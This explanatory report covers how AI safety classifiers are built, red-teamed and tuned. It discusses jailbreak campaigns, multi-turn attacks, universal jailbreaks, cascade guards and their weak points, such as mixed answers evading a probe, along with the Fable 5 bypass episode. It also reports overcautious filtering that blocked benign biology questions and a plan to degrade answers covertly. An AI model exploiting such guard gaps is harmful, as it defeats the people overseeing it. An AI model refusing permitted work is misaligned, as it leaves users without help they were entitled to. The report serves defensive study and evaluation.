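Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed their exchange classifier with eight weapons questions. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as a method that gets more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. To measure detail, they had a language model turn the unguarded model's answers into a rubric, a list of the information a detailed answer would contain. They then called a language model several times to check how many items on the list the guarded model's answer included.

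For example, if the unguarded model satisfies 16 items for a question, an answer from the guarded model counts as harmful when it satisfies at least 8. Harmless text around those items doesn't lower the score, so this grading suits mixed answers better than a general judgement of whether an answer seems safe. But it doesn't record where the harmful part begins, and an answer with a single dangerous detail can fall well below that threshold.

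The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries includes only queries from testers who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused, which excludes people who used the free access for something else. The last system in the paper combines a probe with a separate classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand.

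That is roughly a quarter of the rate for the older pair of separate input and output classifiers. But if both systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a result this favourable to the new one about 15 percent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the campaign for the later systems, replacing four of the eight questions, giving testers sample questions with their rubrics, and raising the maximum reward to $35,000.

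Dividing by the number of attempts also has a weakness, because automation can inflate that number. Testers made 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour, so they must have automated some of the work. A script that sends thousands of near-identical failures lowers the rate without making the system any safer. It therefore helps to also report the hours of work before the first success. This was 30 hours for the last system, the longest for any system in the paper, although testers report these times themselves.

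### What fixed tests miss when testers adapt

A fixed test uses the same prompts whatever the system replies, while a person who gets a refusal can learn from it and try something else. Cisco compared the two approaches on 15 commercial chat models, using about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations in which the attacker adapted. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the two approaches ranked the models differently. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 percent with single prompts to 73 percent in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate with single prompts but the lowest of all in conversations, about 8 percent. These figures don't measure any particular guard, but a ranking of guards based on fixed prompts could be wrong in the same way.

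The November paper from Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies, and failing the whole conversation if any of those replies is inappropriate. Longer conversations then fail more often. If 2 percent of replies are inappropriate and the failures are independent, 18 percent of ten-reply conversations fail, so evaluators need to report conversation length with their results.

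Automated searches can test more attacks than a fixed list, but only those their designers allowed for. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a search in which the research organisation FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a model's safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

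By the formula for tests without a failure, 1,500 unsuccessful attacks suggest that fewer than about 0.2 percent of similar attacks would work. This estimate does not cover methods outside the search. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol does exist. Similarly, no tester in the reward programme for Cunningham and colleagues' earlier cascade found a method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

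Lenin and colleagues repeat the test every week. For four days, outside testers attack a system that has both an input and an output guard. The developers spend the next three days retraining the guards on the successful attacks, assigning each one to the guard that should have stopped it. For the output guard, a person marks where the harmful material begins, and the team adds a harmless answer to the same prompt to the training data. The team tracks three types of attack separately, and two of them produce mixed answers, one with a long harmless opening and one that begins with a refusal. An attack used for training can no longer show whether the guard handles new cases, so some of each week's successful attacks should stay out of training.

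### Rating how serious a failure is

A miss rate counts a missed passage that anyone could find in a library the same as one that gives real help with an attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, has proposed a draft framework for rating that difference. Kumari's *Explained* says the framework is meant to provide a common measure for attempts to bypass AI models' cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the draft gives each bypass method four scores from 0 to 3.

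| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Close to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant expert guidance | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

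The first two scores describe severity, and the last two describe likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how far the others can raise or lower it. A zero means that ordinary security practices should deal with the problem, which may still be harmful.

The Forum is accepting comments on version 1.0 of the scale until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so a developer testing for biological or chemical harm would need a different one. It rates a method that someone has already found, so it cannot replace the miss rate, which measures how often a guard fails.

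Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity scale when it made Claude Fable 5 available again. Both proposals compare a jailbreak with what attackers can already do by other means. The same failure will therefore receive a lower rating as freely available tools improve, even if the guard has not changed. A developer who tracks ratings over several years should record the baseline for each one.

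## Combining classifiers and setting thresholds in use

Any single classifier will keep missing some harmful answers, however carefully its developer ranks and fixes the failures. An operator can catch more of them by adding a second classifier that makes different mistakes.

### Why different errors help

Suppose an operator averages the logits of two equally good classifiers. Whatever both have correctly detected survives the averaging, while their errors partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on how closely the errors are related. If each classifier's errors have standard deviation s and the correlation between them is r, the errors of the average have standard deviation

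s × √((1 + r) / 2).

When r = 1, the two classifiers always err together, so their average is no better than either one. The table shows results for lower correlations, assuming that harmful exchanges score 4s higher than harmless ones on average, errors are normally distributed, and the threshold flags 0.1 percent of harmless exchanges.

| Classifiers | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|
| One alone | 18% |
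| Two, correlation 0.8 | 13% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 6% |
| Two, correlation 0.2 | 2% |

Cunningham and colleagues got more from pairing a probe with a separate classifier than from pairing two separate classifiers, because the two classifiers' scores were more alike. The probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of artificial exchanges, so their scores probably differ because the probe uses activations and the classifiers use text, not because of their training data. If that data left out some type of harm, both could miss it. Attackers also search for exchanges that both classifiers in a pair miss, so a correlation measured on past attacks may make the pair look safer than it is.

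An operator could instead flag an exchange when either classifier flags it. If each misses 20 percent of harmful exchanges and their errors are independent, the pair misses 4 percent, but false alarms nearly double. Averaging the two scores lets the operator set one threshold for the pair and keep false alarms at a chosen rate.

### A probe first, then a second classifier

Running two classifiers on everything would be expensive. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a cascade, in which a probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. When the probe's score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which the team trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two logits:

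z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

If a student's toxicology question gets a logit of +2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier, the final logit is −0.7, a score of 0.33. If the classifier gives +3 instead, the final logit is 2.45 and the score is 0.92. The probe's logit still counts at the second stage. If it is +5, the classifier's logit would have to be below about −6.1 to bring the final score under 0.5.

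The team ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a system records its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 percent. The second classifier therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges that the probe escalated.

At the 0.38 percent refusal rate that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers, the same traffic would produce 38,000 refusals. The cascade accounts for only part of the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate far below 0.38 percent, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

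| System | Refusals per 10 million exchanges | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, rebuilt | 7,300 | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 3,800 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 3,600 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 5,000 | 3.5 |

The refusals include correct ones, so these are not false positive rates. The systems also guarded different models at different times. The clearer gain is in cost, which for a cascade is

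cost = c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages per exchange and e is the share escalated. In the cascade without a probe, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10 percent of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for about 77 percent of that. A probe costs almost nothing, so the total falls to 0.055, about an eighth as much.

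Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in this system in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. This result is best treated as a measure of how hard the system was for those testers to break. Experts outside the bounty programme did break the two-stage cascade that preceded it.

### Asking only when the probe is unsure

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini uses two thresholds on the probe's logit. The system passes the prompt if the logit is below the lower threshold, and flags it without further checks if the logit is above the upper one. If the logit is between the two, the system calls a general language model and uses its classification instead of the probe's. Anthropic's system, by contrast, never refuses an exchange based on the probe without the second classifier.

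The two thresholds can be at different distances from the point where the probe is undecided. An operator more worried about false alarms can raise the upper threshold, so that the language model reviews more of the prompts the probe would have flagged.

The table gives the weighted error of each classifier used alone. This error counts false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, so it is not the share of prompts that the classifier got wrong.

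| Classifier alone | Weighted test error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% |

A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The cascade's error was lowest when it deferred about 8 percent of prompts to Flash. Deferring more raised the error, presumably because the probe was more reliable than Flash on the clearest cases. The cost figure and the lowest error probably come from different settings, since calling Flash on 8 percent of prompts should cost closer to a twelfth as much as calling it on all of them. The error bars of most settings overlap, so the uncertainty is large. The researchers also say their methods don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

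That error gives a weight of 50 to the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to the miss rate, and 2 to the false alarm rate on security questions that resemble attacks. Because these weights apply to rates and attacks are rare, a single missed attack still counts for more than a single false alarm on an ordinary prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, one percentage point of false alarms interrupts about 100 of every 10,000 prompts, while one point of misses lets through an average of 0.01 attacks. With the false alarm rate weighted ten times as heavily as the miss rate, one missed attack therefore counts as much as 1,000 false alarms.

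OpenAI's two-stage system filters by topic first. The GPT-5 system card, as Cunningham and colleagues quote it, describes the first tier as "a fast, topical classifier model" that decides whether content is related to biology. A second classifier, which takes more compute, then examines only the content that this filter selects. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm, and a refusal or warning at the start of an answer does not hide the topic. However, every legitimate biology question needs the second check. A topic filter can also miss a short harmful passage if most of the answer is about something else and the filter judges the answer as a whole.

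### Settings that matter for mixed answers

The second classifier checks only the answers that the first one, the probe, escalates. The share of harmful answers the cascade catches is therefore the share the probe escalates multiplied by the share of those that the second classifier refuses. If the probe escalates 99 percent and the second classifier refuses 90 percent of those, the cascade catches about 89 percent. If a harmless opening lowers the probe's scores so that it escalates only 70 percent of mixed answers, the cascade catches 63 percent, and even a perfect second classifier could not raise that above 70 percent.

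The first threshold should therefore be low enough to catch weak signals. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold in their earlier cascade to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections. Doubling the escalated share from 5.5 to 11 percent would double the computation, but the system would still use only about a ninth as much as running the second classifier on everything. The operator should check this threshold on mixed answers in particular, because a probe that escalates nearly every plainly harmful answer may still pass many mixed ones.

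A low threshold can also cause the probe to escalate an answer before the harm begins. Suppose the probe reacts to the subject at token 30, and the second classifier correctly finds nothing wrong. If the harmful passage starts at token 200, that check didn't cover it. The system has to call the second classifier again, for example after every further 50 tokens while the probe's score stays high, and once more at the end of the answer.

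The second check also takes time, and the user can keep reading during it unless the application holds back a buffer of text. The buffer should be long enough to cover both the probe's reaction time and the second classifier's delay. If the probe needs 10 harmful tokens to react, the second classifier takes 0.4 seconds, and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the buffer has to hold 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 30 tokens. The user then waits an extra 0.6 seconds for the answer to start, but the text arrives at its usual speed after that. A guard that takes 200 harmful tokens to react would need a buffer of at least four seconds, which many users would notice.

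An operator can shorten the wait by holding back only enough text for the probe to react and pausing the display when the probe escalates an answer. With the figures above, most users would wait 0.2 seconds, and only those with escalated answers would notice a further pause. The operator should test the buffer in the full application, since Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could make a working classifier ineffective.

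Even well-configured classifiers protect only the traffic that passes through them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing the company's own risk report, that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A refusal rate measured on protected traffic cannot reveal such a gap.

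### Choosing a threshold by what each error costs

Suppose a score p is the true probability that an answer is harmful, a missed harmful answer costs M, and a false alarm costs F. Blocking the answer is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so the best threshold is

p* = F / (F + M).

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.91 |
| Equal | 0.50 |
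| 10 times | 0.09 |
| 100 times | 0.01 |

A single threshold for all subjects is therefore hard to justify. An operator could reasonably block a procedure for making a nerve agent at a score of 0.01 and let an insult through at 0.8, because the two differ so much in M. Using different thresholds requires a classifier that scores each category of harm separately.

F also depends on the action taken. Suppose a miss is 10 times as harmful as a refusal. If passing the request to a weaker model harms the user only a fifth as much as a refusal, the threshold falls from 0.09 to about 0.02. The operator can also set several thresholds for the same score, recording the answer at the lowest, passing the request to a weaker model at a higher one and stopping the answer at the highest.

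The formula assumes that the scores are real probabilities. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers will give scores that are much too high when harm is rare in traffic. The operator has to recalibrate the scores on real traffic, or choose each threshold by the false positive rate it produces there.

### Review after the user has the answer

A classifier that runs after an answer has been delivered cannot block it but can evaluate the full text. Its false positives take up a reviewer's time instead of interrupting a user, so its threshold can be lower.

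*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic has run since June. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it, whether Claude refused, and why. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more tokens.

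On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they leave out any harm that both missed. Some of the "false positives" may be real misuse, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. At a 1 percent false positive rate, 10 million harmless conversations would still produce 100,000 flags, and reviewers would need the priority score to decide where to start.

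Claude's self-assessment system leaves blocking to the real-time classifiers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Anthropic accepts that the system may miss harm when users deliberately try to evade it. A user who has persuaded the model that a request is innocent may also have skewed its assessment, so self-assessment is a less independent check than a separate classifier.

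Later review requires someone to keep the conversations. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began to require that all business traffic on its most capable models be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. In November 2026 the company released a public beta for organisations that don't want it to retain their data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that these customers store the conversations in their own cloud accounts, where automated systems look for patterns across requests. The alerts contain no prompts or answers, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations.

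### What strict filters cost: Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 shows what users lose when an operator sets very low thresholds. At its launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic used classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier fired, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus, because Anthropic preferred an overly broad filter to a later launch.

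Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05 percent refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which counts exchanges and covers fewer subjects. If refusals were independent and occurred in 0.05 percent of exchanges, a session of 20 exchanges would have about a 1 percent chance of at least one. The average also doesn't show how often this happened to a biologist, whose requests nearly all fell within the filter. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published by Understanding AI, reports that even "What is protein?" led to a downgrade the day after launch. The same question later got a normal answer.

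Anthropic originally planned to lower the quality of Fable's answers, without telling the user, when requests seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. After two days of protest, it switched to a visible fallback. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. It called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The visible version was still better for users, because they can't correct for a false alarm they don't know about.

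The filters became stricter before they became more precise. Anthropic acknowledged that a new cybersecurity classifier, introduced at the end of June, flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Biology fallbacks fell 85 percent in August because of rewritten rules and retraining, not simply a higher threshold. Fable can now help with lab results, symptoms and much clinical work, but Anthropic still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to the weaker Opus 5.

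Some users could expect roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its greater cyber abilities, and its filters were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. These are the company's own measurements, and the percentage reduction doesn't show how many false alarms remain.

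Anthropic has also begun to vary its safeguards by user. Approved cyber defenders can use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber filters lifted, and a verification programme gives life scientists more permissive biology filters. This reduces false alarms for the people most affected by them, but safety then depends partly on checking who those people are.

### Whether a guardrail must be impossible to circumvent

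The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5 launched. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

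According to Fortune (2026), the White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic said that the authorities had not identified specific concerns. Officials later demanded more, telling *Wired* that Anthropic could not release Fable again until it guaranteed that nobody could circumvent the safeguards, according to a summary by the Russian site vc.ru. They would not debate how serious the bypass was, because the National Security Agency had confirmed that the restrictions could be disabled. They also wanted Anthropic to search all its frontier models for bypasses and report them.

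Security experts objected to both the standard and the reading of the evidence. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, had seen the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what ordinary defenders would ask (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). More than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They argued that other models could find such flaws too, and that the controls deprived defenders of the best tools while Chinese open models were only months behind (The Decoder, *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*).

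Anthropic tested other models for comparison. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin of probably harmless requests. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but its evidence agrees with what Moussouris said of the report. The evidence covers only one bypass, so it does not show that the next would be as minor.

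The developers argue that safeguards should make misuse slow and difficult. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones take enough effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average and may leave hundreds of flagged requests. This argument depends on someone noticing those requests. It is also weaker once a working method becomes public, because the next user doesn't have to repeat the search, and weaker still when one success is enough to cause severe harm.

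In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, IBM security engineer Jeff Crume calls the effort "a losing battle" but one still worth fighting. He adds that some developers will provide guardrails and others won't, so even a perfect guardrail on Fable would not keep such abilities from attackers for long.

The officials had reason not to let the company that wanted to sell the model judge the severity. Their demand for active testing and reporting was also practical, and Anthropic has since promised to share significant jailbreaks with the government promptly. But no developer can prove that a bypass doesn't exist, however many tests it runs.

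The government lifted the controls on 30 June without a guarantee that the reported technique would always be blocked. Anthropic had by then trained a classifier that blocks it in over 99 percent of cases. In September, Anthropic loosened the restrictions further with Fable 5.1, and it now lets all its users search source code for vulnerabilities.
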